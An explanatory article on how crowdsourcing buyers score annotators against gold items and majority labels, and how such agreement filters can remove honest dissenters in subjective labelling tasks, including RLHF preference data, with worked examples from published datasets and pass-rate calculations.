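# Quality control of annotators by agreement, and how it filters out dissent

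## How crowd labels are collected and why annotators are checked

Data annotation means labeling texts, images or other material so that researchers can train or test machine learning models. Much of this work is crowdsourced, meaning that large numbers of people do it online for small payments. Buyers of the labels seldom meet these annotators and need some way to tell careful work from careless work. They commonly do this by measuring agreement. They compare each person's answers with everyone else's, or with answers they settled beforehand, and distrust the people who differ most.

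Checking annotators by how often they agree with others makes sense when each question has a correct answer, because someone who keeps differing from everyone else is probably making mistakes. But many labelling projects ask what people prefer, value or find offensive. Two careful people can answer such questions differently, so an agreement check can remove an honest person for holding an uncommon view.

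### From items to labels

A project begins with a set of items to label, such as headlines, photographs or pairs of chatbot responses. The buyer writes instructions with the question and the permitted answers, then posts the items on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where annotators (the people who do the labelling) choose the work they want. Buyers usually pay per item. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) puts the typical rate at a few cents per question.

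Buyers normally ask several annotators to label the same item. This overlap multiplies the cost, but it keeps one person's mistake from deciding the label. Aggregation then reduces the several answers to one. The simplest method is a majority vote, which picks the answer most annotators gave, called the majority label. It counts every annotator equally, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can work poorly when annotators differ in reliability or when the budget allows only a few answers per item. A weighted vote gives more weight to the more accurate annotators, so the buyer must estimate accuracy first.

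Developers then train a model on the merged labels as if they were facts, or hold them back as an answer key for grading a model's output. The large image collection ImageNet, which drove much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 Mechanical Turk annotators, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. Some newer systems skip the merging and train on the individual answers, estimating each annotator's reliability as they train. A developer who receives only the merged labels cannot tell a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

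Language models depend on a kind of label called the preference comparison, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two possible responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses annotators preferred. They then adjust the language model so that its own responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. (A later variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.) If the buyer removes some annotators before this training starts, their preferences do not affect the scores.

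### Careless work and honest disagreement

Marketplace accounts are anonymous. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, an early test of Mechanical Turk for language research, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) note that a buyer who requests labels from ten accounts cannot be certain of reaching ten people, since one person may break the rules by holding several accounts. Payment per item also rewards speed. As long as the buyer approves the work, someone who clicks without reading earns as much per item as someone who reads closely, and finishes more items in an hour. A few annotators often do a large part of a project, so one careless person among them can account for thousands of labels.

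Different kinds of bad work leave different traces in the data. An annotator who clicks at random gives answers unrelated to the items. Another gives the same answer every time, such as "no" to every question about whether a comment is harmful. If most of the comments are harmless, this annotator will usually match the majority answer without having read anything.

An annotator who misreads the instructions may label every item attentively and still get it wrong, for example by taking 1 to be the best score when the buyer meant it as the worst. These errors are consistent, so a buyer who notices the pattern may be able to reverse them. Fatigue affects only part of a person's work. Someone who labels the first two hundred items carefully may skim the next three hundred, and a single score for the whole session then describes neither part well.

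A spammer is an annotator who answers without doing the task, whether at random or by repeating one answer. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) collects conflicting definitions of the term. Some researchers identify spammers by random answers, others by a repeated pattern that gets the work done quickly, and some reserve the word for people who cheat on purpose. The paper also cites earlier work in which genuine annotators failed attention checks for innocent reasons. The definition matters because a check for randomness may miss someone who always answers "no".

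A dissenter is an annotator who does the task honestly and often disagrees with the majority. Suppose a buyer asks whether jokes are offensive, and one annotator reads every joke, follows the instructions, and objects to jokes about religion that most of the others find harmless. If the buyer looks only at how often her answers match the majority label, she may score no better than someone who clicked at random. The jokes about religion are contested items, meaning that groups of honest annotators hold different views on them. Her disagreements are concentrated on these items, while a random clicker's are spread across the whole job, but a single agreement percentage doesn't show this difference.

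### Checks, scores and what buyers do with them

Buyers on Mechanical Turk can screen annotators before the work starts, admitting only those who have passed a short test or who have a high enough share of previously accepted work. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a study of how annotation projects manage quality, describes such filters as common and adds that buyers can adjust the test's difficulty to make selection more or less strict. It also recommends training, because annotators are often unsure of the task early on, and feedback in both directions, which can lead to better guidelines. Training and feedback are a more natural remedy for misread instructions than excluding annotators is.

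Other checks run during the work. A gold item is one whose accepted answer the buyer sets in advance. The buyer usually hides it among the ordinary items so that annotators cannot give it special care. Jin and colleagues describe platforms that use gold items first in an entry quiz and then unannounced during the task, to remove people whose accuracy falls too low. If nobody has supplied accepted answers, a buyer can compare annotators with the majority label, or use a statistical model that estimates the right answers and the annotators' reliability together.

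Some of these models produce a competence score for each annotator, which estimates how often that person gives the supposed true label rather than guessing. The model usually has no outside source for the true label, so it infers it from the annotators' own answers. An agreement filter is any rule that drops or down-weights annotators because their answers differ from the majority, from gold items or from a consensus that a model has inferred. Alternatives include attention checks and time spent on the task, but according to Fleisig and colleagues, filtering on the labels themselves remains common.

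A buyer can respond to an annotator's low score in several ways. Dropping the annotator discards all of their answers, including the good ones. Jin and colleagues note that other annotators then have to redo the work, which takes more money and time. Down-weighting keeps all the answers but gives some of them less influence on the merged label. Trimming removes only the individual labels that look wrong.

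Suppose three annotators call a comment harmless and two call it harmful, so 40% of the answers are "harmful".

| Action against the two in the minority | Result on this comment | Their answers to other items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 2, or 40% "harmful" | Count in full |
| Drop both annotators | 3 to 0 | Disappear |
| Halve their weight | 3 to 1, or 25% "harmful" | Count for half |
| Trim these two labels | 3 to 0 | Count in full |

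The majority label is "harmless" in every row, so a buyer who keeps only that label will see no change on this comment, but one who wants to know how many people find it harmful will get three different answers. The 3 to 0 result is an improvement if the comment has a correct label and the two annotators got it wrong, but it loses information if they were reporting an honest reaction.

People confuse these actions partly because the same score can be used for more than one of them. MACE, a model whose competence scores are widely used, normally weighs all the answers and excludes nobody. Fleisig and colleagues report that other researchers have used these scores to exclude every annotator below a chosen cut-off. They also distinguish methods of this kind, which judge annotators, from VariErr, which tries to separate errors from plausible variation one label at a time. Judging individual labels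 works well for annotators who tire, since their early work is sound, but poorly for spammers, whose answers carry no information even when they happen to be right.

### Two studies behind the practice

The idea of judging annotators without an answer key comes from medicine. Patient records contain measurement errors, and different clinicians may record the same patient differently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating each clinician's error rates even when the patient's "true" response is unavailable, as it often is. In outline, the method estimates the true answers from what the clinicians recorded, uses them to estimate how often each clinician errs, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

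In the original data, described by Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, five anaesthetists used the same standard forms to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated the forms three times, several weeks apart. When Pullin and colleagues fitted a modern version of the model, it gave a nearly certain answer for 40 of the 45 patients, and the most common errors were of one point on the scale. These data suit the method because the raters were experts with the same information, and each patient plausibly had a correct rating. Pullin and colleagues say that the aim is to recover each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

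In 2008, Snow and colleagues tested whether cheap non-expert labels could replace expert ones. For five language tasks that already had expert labels, they collected ten answers per item on Mechanical Turk and combined each item's answers by voting or averaging. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

| Task | Ten non-experts, pooled | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the emotions in a headline | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
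| Rating how similar two words are | Correlation of 0.95 with earlier ratings | 0.96 in an earlier ten-person study |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | 91% and 96% agreement between experts |
| Deciding which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Choosing the meaning of "president" in a passage | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software of the time |

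On the headline task, it took four non-experts on average to match one expert, but the number varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, nine were needed for surprise, and even ten were too few for fear. In the "president" task, the pooled answer differed from the expert label only once. The annotators had voted nine to one against the expert label, which was found on inspection to be wrong. Gold labels can therefore be wrong, and an annotator who answers such an item correctly can be marked as having failed it.

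Snow and colleagues also tried weighting each annotator's vote by past performance on items with expert labels, an approach they credit to Dawid and Skene. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on the sentence task and 3.4% on the ordering of events. An annotator whose answers were pure noise received no vote. One who tended to contradict the expert labels received a negative vote, so a "yes" from that person counted as evidence for "no". This recovers useful information from someone who has misread the scale, but it would be a strange way to treat someone with an unusual opinion.

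The 2008 result helped to make the case for crowd labels, but it concerned short tasks with multiple-choice or numerical answers. Like the work of 1979, it also assumed that every item has one true answer. That is easy to accept for the order of two events, but harder to accept for the emotions in a headline. When Snow and colleagues compared each expert's headline ratings with the average of the other five, the typical correlation was only 0.46 for both anger and surprise. They still used the experts' average as the standard, so an annotator who found anger in a headline when most experts did not was counted as less accurate, however carefully they had read it.

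## Deciding whether the labelling task has a correct answer

Before judging annotators by agreement, a buyer has to know whether disagreement would mean that someone made a mistake. In a factual task, each item has the same correct answer for every annotator. A taste-based task asks for the annotator's own preference, value or reaction, so two honest and careful answers can differ.

It is hard to say whether preference comparisons for language models have a correct answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with them, reports that its comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two texts were similar. Annotators often disagreed, which made quality control harder for the company that supplied the labels.

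### Four roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what annotators contribute to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model on their judgments. One possibility is that they extend the designers' judgment. The designers don't have time to look at every pair of responses, so they hire people to answer as the designers would. If a designer thinks an annotator got an item wrong, the designer can overrule the label.

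Annotators may instead supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine. The designers then have a reason to take a surprising answer seriously, because the annotator may know something they don't. The evidence can also concern a population's preferences, such as whether people in a certain country find a word offensive. A representative sample can supply this evidence by reporting their own reactions, and a few people who are unusually good at judging what others think might also be able to supply it.

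The remaining possibility Coyne describes is that annotators have authority and act as a "mini-legislature". Their decisions then give the developer a reason to act because of who made them, whether or not the annotators have detected a correct answer. A lone hired annotator has no such authority, but Coyne argues that a group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer had agreed to let them decide.

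| Role of the annotators | Whom to select | Gold items | Agreement statistics | Merging the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Suitable, with the designers' answers as the key | Suitable | One label per item is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Suitable if the key has a reliable source | Suitable | One label per item is usually enough |
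| Give evidence about a population's preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Avoid | Avoid | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Hold authority as representatives | A random, representative group | Avoid | Avoid | Needs a moral argument about fairness; majority vote is the usual starting point |

The table follows Coyne except on gold items for facts. Coyne treats an answer key written by the designers as a sign that annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment. But a buyer can also take the key from an outside source, such as a pharmacy reference for questions about doses, and the gold items then test whether annotators know the facts.

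Agreement checks suit tasks that ask for facts or the designers' judgments, because all the annotators are trying to find the same answer. If most of them agree, the most likely explanation is that they have found it. When a buyer wants to know a population's preferences, there is no single answer to find, and the buyer needs to measure how the annotators' answers vary. Suppose 30 people in a representative sample of 100 find a word offensive, and an agreement filter removes 15 of them. The estimate falls from 30% to 15 out of 85, or about 18%. Agreement among the remaining annotators rises, so the data look better even though the estimate is worse. If the annotators have the authority to decide the answer, the filter resembles expelling legislators for voting with the minority.

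Annotators can sometimes tell from the wording of a question which role they have. Those asked "Which best fits company policy?" are extending someone else's judgment, whereas those asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" are estimating public opinion. Many instructions don't make the role clear. If annotators are told only to judge whether a response is harmful, one may apply what she takes to be the company's rules while another goes by his own values. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

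Coyne chooses the annotators' role by looking at the standard for judging an answer. A dose is right or wrong whatever anyone believes, so annotators give evidence about a fact. Offensiveness depends on what a community thinks, so annotators give evidence about preferences. Coyne lets the designers decide whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, since no independent standard exists and the product is theirs. Political controversies call for giving annotators the authority to decide. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election result is a fact, but the annotators would be deciding how the chatbot should behave.

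Combining roles can defeat a project's purpose. If a developer recruits a representative group and then drops the members who disagree with its staff, it destroys the independence that gave the group its authority. But if a developer wants its product to follow community standards, it should choose annotators who know the community, even though the designers set that goal.

### When a majority is evidence of the truth

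The case for trusting a majority on factual questions goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem of 1785 concerns a group that votes between two options, like a jury deciding on guilt. If one option is correct, each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

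Let *p* be the chance that any one annotator is right. A majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. If *p* is 0.6, this probability is 0.648. Five annotators raise it to 0.683, and 101 raise it to about 0.98. When annotators do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If *p* is 0.4, perhaps because the question is misleading, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

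Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the independence condition implausible. They point out that if it held in large democracies, a majority vote between two options would be practically infallible. Annotators also share sources of error, since they read the same unclear instructions and may look up the same mistaken web page. If 101 annotators all copy a source that is right 60% of the time, their unanimous answer is also right only 60% of the time.

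Even when all the conditions hold, a narrow vote is weak evidence about the annotator who was outvoted. Suppose both answers were equally likely beforehand, and three annotators who are each right 60% of the time split two to one. The dissenting vote cancels one of the others, which leaves the majority with a 60% chance of being right. A buyer who marks the dissenter as wrong will therefore be mistaken in 40% of such cases.

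A question of taste doesn't meet the condition that there be a correct answer, so annotators can't be more or less likely to be right. Even if a thousand people independently prefer an excited tone, the buyer learns only that many people like it. The buyer could ask a factual question instead, such as which tone most people prefer. But an annotator who reports her own preference is then one of the people being counted, and she has made no error if she is in the minority.

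### Asking annotators to apply a rule or give a reaction

A buyer can sometimes give a subjective question a correct answer by writing a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). The buyer puts one belief into detailed guidelines and asks annotators to apply it even if they disagree. Descriptive annotation asks for the annotators' own beliefs, much as a survey does. A researcher studying how opinions on hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

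To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

| Question | Guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
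| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines gave most posts a correct answer, and an annotator who missed it had misapplied the rules. The labels therefore record whether a post breaks those guidelines. They cannot show that the guidelines define hate speech well, because annotators would apply a bad rule just as consistently if it were clear enough. In Coyne's terms, the annotators are extending the judgment of whoever wrote the guidelines.

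The group with the short definition matters most for quality control. Its question sounded objective, but its members agreed no better than people asked for their feelings, and the posts that caused disagreement were not systematically different. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance tend to rely on their own views. A buyer who supplies a one-paragraph definition and then removes low-agreement annotators is therefore probably removing some people for their opinions. The experiment was small and used one type of content, but the gap between the groups is large.

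According to Röttger and colleagues, an agreement statistic in descriptive work can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators worked. In prescriptive work, low agreement is a reason to investigate, because either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, which is not the annotator's fault.

Both kinds of project take a lot of work to do properly. A prescriptive project needs detailed guidelines. Facebook's moderators worked from about 300 pages of them, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. A descriptive project needs enough people per item to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 annotators but could cover only 15 texts. Many datasets have too few annotators to represent a population and guidelines that are not detailed enough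 to determine a correct answer.

### Four tests to run on a pilot

Before choosing a filter, a buyer can give a small batch of items to a few careful annotators and check what could settle each disagreement. For a factual item, the buyer should be able to name something that would, such as a measurement, a passage in the source text or a clause in the guidelines. If only more votes could decide it, the item is probably a matter of taste.

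Annotators sometimes disagree because the question is incomplete. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer. A buyer who marks one of them wrong will penalize people for reading the question differently, and would do better to rewrite the question.

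An annotation form can also hide the fact that several answers are acceptable. Chua and colleagues chose 107 prompts about Malaysian life on which cultural or religious background might matter, and had three people judge each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two people, but a forced choice would have kept only one response. This figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it may seem, because participants accepted 65% of the responses overall, and random approvals at that rate would produce such a result on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. Even so, letting annotators accept more than one response is an easy way to find out whether a task has a single answer.

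The next test is whether careful annotators converge once they have more information. The buyer gives the same background material to two annotators who disagree and asks them to reconsider separately, so that neither gives way to the other. If they then agree, one of them probably lacked a fact. The material must not reveal which answer the buyer prefers, because the annotators may converge on that answer to please the buyer.

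Another check is to repeat some items later. An annotator with a settled view will usually give the same answer again, whereas someone who guessed often won't. Consistency doesn't prove that the question is a matter of taste, since someone who has misread the scale is consistent too. If two annotators reread the instructions and still stand by opposite answers, taste becomes the more likely explanation.

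Finally, the buyer can look at whether dissent follows group lines, a pattern that random clicking would not produce. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Chua and colleagues point to a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% between keeping special privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% favoured the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

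Groups can also disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. An annotator who doesn't know a dialect may take a friendly expression for an insult, and this is an error even if many people from the same background make it. The buyer can explain the expression and ask again. If the annotator still objects, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

These tests work better on single items than on whole projects, because a subjective task can contain items on which nearly everyone agrees. Röttger and colleagues describe an eight-country study in which people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in every country judged support for mass murder very harmful.

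### Splitting a comparison of two chatbot answers

A preference comparison often mixes factual questions with questions of taste. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to tell a ten-year-old, in no more than two sentences, when the Berlin Wall fell. Response A gives the correct year, 1989, in three dry sentences. Response B gives 1991 in two sentences, one of them a joke. Three annotators prefer A and two prefer B. The buyer cannot tell from the vote alone whether the two who chose B missed the wrong date, cared more about the length limit or enjoyed the joke.

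Asking about accuracy separately removes much of the doubt. Anyone can check the date in a history book, so an annotator who marks response B as accurate has made a mistake, and the buyer can use the accuracy question as a gold item. Part of the question about following instructions is just as easy, because the annotator only has to count the sentences. Deciding whether a ten-year-old would understand the response takes more judgment. The buyer could ask teachers, or write a rule about vocabulary and sentence length.

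Tone is the part that depends on taste. If the buyer wants to know what users like, the useful result is the share of a suitable sample who prefer the joke, and an annotator who dislikes it hasn't made a mistake. If the developer has decided that its chatbot should never joke with children, it can say so in the guidelines. Annotators then only have to judge whether the response contains a joke.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some evidence that splitting a question reduces disagreement. Annotators who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for annotators who gave one overall preference. Some people giving an overall preference seem to have seen the same strengths and faults and weighted them differently. But much disagreement remained after the split, so splitting a question does not make each part factual.

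Coyne also recommends splitting the task, with a different process for each quality, and admits that this takes more computing power. Either the designers or a wider group must then decide how to combine the results, for example how much accuracy to give up for humour. Asking for a single overall preference doesn't remove this decision, because each annotator then chooses a weighting privately.

### How developers have chosen annotators

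In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, annotators extended the designers' judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the screening test used to choose a team of about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement for each, along with an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and the researchers weighed all of this in the final selection.

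*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier project, suggests how demanding the 75% figure was. Researchers on that project agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and annotators agreed with researchers on about 77%. On a task of that kind, a typical researcher could miss a 75% cut-off if a colleague had written the answer key. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. The team also tried leaving out annotators with poorer agreement and reported that it "did not help".

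The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that "we are aligning to our preferences," and they did not claim that they, their annotators or their customers were the right source of those preferences. Coyne still finds the screening inconsistent. Asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize makes sense if annotators know things the researchers don't, but testing candidates for agreement with the researchers may exclude people for using that knowledge.

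OpenAI tested its results on a second set of annotators from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened team did. This is good evidence that the improvement was not limited to the people OpenAI had selected. It is weaker evidence about contested items, because people who disagree about politics can still agree that one model follows instructions better than another. Most comparisons in the training data had only one annotator, so OpenAI could not use them to see where annotators disagreed.

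OpenAI also changed which qualities annotators should prioritise during the project. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who followed both sets of instructions could reverse her choice between the same two responses without changing her opinion of either.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, by contrast did not filter annotators by agreement. Its researchers reviewed the roughly 20 most productive annotators, who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They also banned a small number of annotators for very low-quality data. Otherwise, they largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and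 "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, heavily filtered dataset.

When the researchers later compared their own choices with the annotators', the two matched about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor by the standards of similar projects. Random choices would match 50% of the time. The researchers' approach avoided removing annotators for their opinions, but the remaining group was not representative. It consisted mainly of US-based Mechanical Turk workers, a few of whom did most of the work, and a preference for good writers may favour people from some backgrounds over others.

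Without a check on accuracy, some factual errors also went undetected. For example, annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A majority vote protects poorly against a mistake that many annotators share, as the independence condition in Condorcet's theorem implies. A few gold items about whether links work could have caught this mistake without testing anyone's opinions.

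NVIDIA filtered much more heavily for *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset for training reward models (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored the response, and the researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. Suppose the first three helpfulness scores are 4, 3 and 0, and the next two are 4 and 1. The dataset keeps 4, 4 and 3, so the response appears to have general approval even though two of the five people rated it poorly.

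The company that supplied the labels also removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy or whose agreement with others was consistently low. The researchers then dropped samples whose helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. In all, filtering removed roughly half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Clearer guidelines may have produced part of the first increase, but the published figures don't separate this from the effect of discarding conflicting labels.

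Wang and colleagues filtered their data because early trials suggested that agreement was crucial for training. Their best reward model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a standard test, but RewardBench designates one response to each prompt as the better one, so it doesn't measure how well a model represents divided opinion. In the finished dataset, helpfulness scores correlated at 0.94 with correctness scores, which suggests that "helpful" largely meant "correct". If so, much of the task was factual and the filter is easier to defend, although the correlation comes from data that had already been filtered. The researchers acknowledged that some differences reflect individual preference, and say they chose the 2-point limit to balance the amount of data they kept against the noise in it.

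*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) again keeps the three judgments that agree best and excludes samples on which even these differ widely. It explains that such a task was probably "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. If they missed something, a second look by careful annotators might correct the error, but if the task is subjective, the disagreement may be the correct result.

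*HPSv3* (2025) trained a model to predict which images people prefer. It used gold items, though it describes the task as inherently subjective. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, with 80% convergence. Prospective annotators then had to match the accepted choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who chose at random would pass less than 1% of the time, so the test is good at stopping spammers. But an honest person whose taste matches the accepted choice on 75% of such pairs would fail about 59% of the time. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence among them, so the model learned from images on which people nearly all agreed.

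### Filtering for a developer's own policy

A developer may want annotators to apply its policy regardless of their opinions of it. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset for training safer chatbots, reports that its researchers and annotators disagreed about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalization of marijuana. The researchers concluded that their criteria for harm had been too simple, and after they revised the criteria, agreement in their quality tests rose by about 15%. They accepted a batch of labels only if a sample reached 90% agreement in their checks.

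Such a filter is legitimate if the developer is open about its purpose. Coyne notes that companies own their systems and have a reputation to protect, which gives them some claim to decide how those systems respond. Leaving the decision to the developer also makes clear who is responsible if the system causes harm. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let other people read and challenge the chosen belief. An annotator who disagrees with the policy can still apply it, and one who labels by personal opinion instead has not done the job the buyer described.

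Coyne also thinks that letting a few designers decide matters that affect many people risks being elitist and paternalistic, and favours giving the public more authority over high-impact decisions. Someone who rejects that view can still object when a developer describes its own choices as the public's. Coyne calls this misattribution and compares it to "agency laundering", because responsibility seems to pass to the annotators while the designers keep control.

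Suppose a developer selects annotators who agree with its policy, and 95% of them approve of a response. The developer can truthfully report that people trained on its policy found the response acceptable under that policy. To say that 95% of the public approve, it would need to ask a representative sample for their own views, without removing anyone because of their answers.

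## Scoring annotators against gold items and the majority

A buyer who already knows the answers to some items, called gold items, can score annotators as soon as they start work. Without gold items, the buyer has to wait until several people have labelled the same items and then compare their labels. Toloka's *Majority vote*, a 2023 help page from a labelling marketplace, recommends majority scores if the buyer can't keep adding gold items or wants a second check.

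### Writing and hiding gold items

Appen, a data-labelling company, calls gold items "test questions", and Toloka calls them "control tasks". Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends writing 50 to 100 test questions for a job, basing each answer on the instructions, and making the questions indistinguishable from the other items. They should be hard enough to test annotators but easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions to answer correctly.

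A job needs many gold items because Appen shows each one to an annotator only once. According to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, the default is one gold item per page of work, and annotators can't continue once they have seen every gold item. If a job has 50 gold items and five go into an entry quiz, each annotator can complete at most 45 pages.

Buyers also have to replace gold items, since people who return to a job can learn the answers. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent filing, describes a system that removes older gold items and any that are "too subjective". The system chooses new ones based on annotators' responses and past accuracy. This saves the cost of hiring experts, but a mistake that most annotators share can become the accepted answer.

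The mix of answers in the gold set also affects the accuracy of the majority labels. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) asked annotators whether products matched a shopper's search. About 83% of the results were "Not Matching". The researchers divided annotators among five versions of the job that differed only in the mix of gold answers. The most even gold set, with 47% "Not Matching" and 45% "Matching", produced the most accurate majority labels, at 87.67%. A gold set with roughly the same skew as the data produced 85% accuracy, and answering "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%.

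Individual annotators were more accurate with the skewed gold set (79%, against 75% with the even one), probably because they had learned to favour the most common answer. Only 17 to 37 people passed the entry stage in each version, so the difference in majority accuracy is modest evidence. A clearer advantage of an even mix is that it catches people who give the same answer every time.

Gold items can be easier to spot if harmful comments are overrepresented among them. Suppose each page has one gold item and nine ordinary comments, of which 5% are harmful on average. If half the gold items are harmful, more than half of all the harmful comments an annotator sees will be gold. An annotator who notices this could take care over obviously harmful comments and rush through the rest. A buyer can reduce this risk by mixing in more harmful comments that aren't gold, if it has a way to find them.

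### Setting the pass mark

According to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, annotators who fail the gold test used as an entry quiz receive no pay and can never work on that job. If they pass but later fall below the minimum accuracy, Appen discards all their answers and collects new ones.

Suppose a buyer uses 20 yes/no gold items and requires 16 correct answers, the same pass mark as in the HPSv3 screening test. If an annotator has the same chance *p* of matching each gold answer, and the items are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right:

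P(pass) = Σ C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 16 to 20

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items the annotator gets right. There are 4,845 ways to get exactly 16 right, so for an annotator who is right 85% of the time, the first term is 4,845 × 0.85¹⁶ × 0.15⁴, or 18.2%. The other four terms are 24.3%, 22.9%, 13.7% and 3.9%. All five add up to 83%, so this annotator fails about 17% of the time.

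A random clicker has a *p* of 0.5 and about a 0.6% chance of passing. But someone who always answers "No" will pass every time if 16 of the gold answers are "No". With ten "Yes" and ten "No" answers, that person always scores 10 and fails.

Now suppose the items ask for a personal reaction, and an honest annotator disagrees with the gold answer on 30% of them. Her *p* is 0.7, and she fails about 76% of the time. A longer test doesn't help her, as the following figures show for a pass mark of 80%.

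| Gold items | Needed to pass | Annotator who is right 85% of the time fails | Honest annotator who matches 70% of gold answers fails | Random clicker passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 17% | 76% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 40 | 12% | 92% | Less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 80 | 7% | 98% | Less than 0.01% |

A longer test reduces the effect of luck. This helps the accurate annotator, whose true rate is above the pass mark, because only bad luck can make her fail. The annotator with different tastes has a true rate below the pass mark, so measuring it more precisely makes that annotator more likely to fail.

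Lowering the pass mark to 14 out of 20 reduces the failure rate to about 2% for the accurate annotator and 39% for the one with different tastes, but it lets about 6% of random clickers pass. Choosing clearer items works better. If careful people get 95% of the items right, only about 0.3% of them will fail at the original pass mark of 16. The buyer should therefore use only items that no careful person would dispute, and enough of them to make lucky passes rare.

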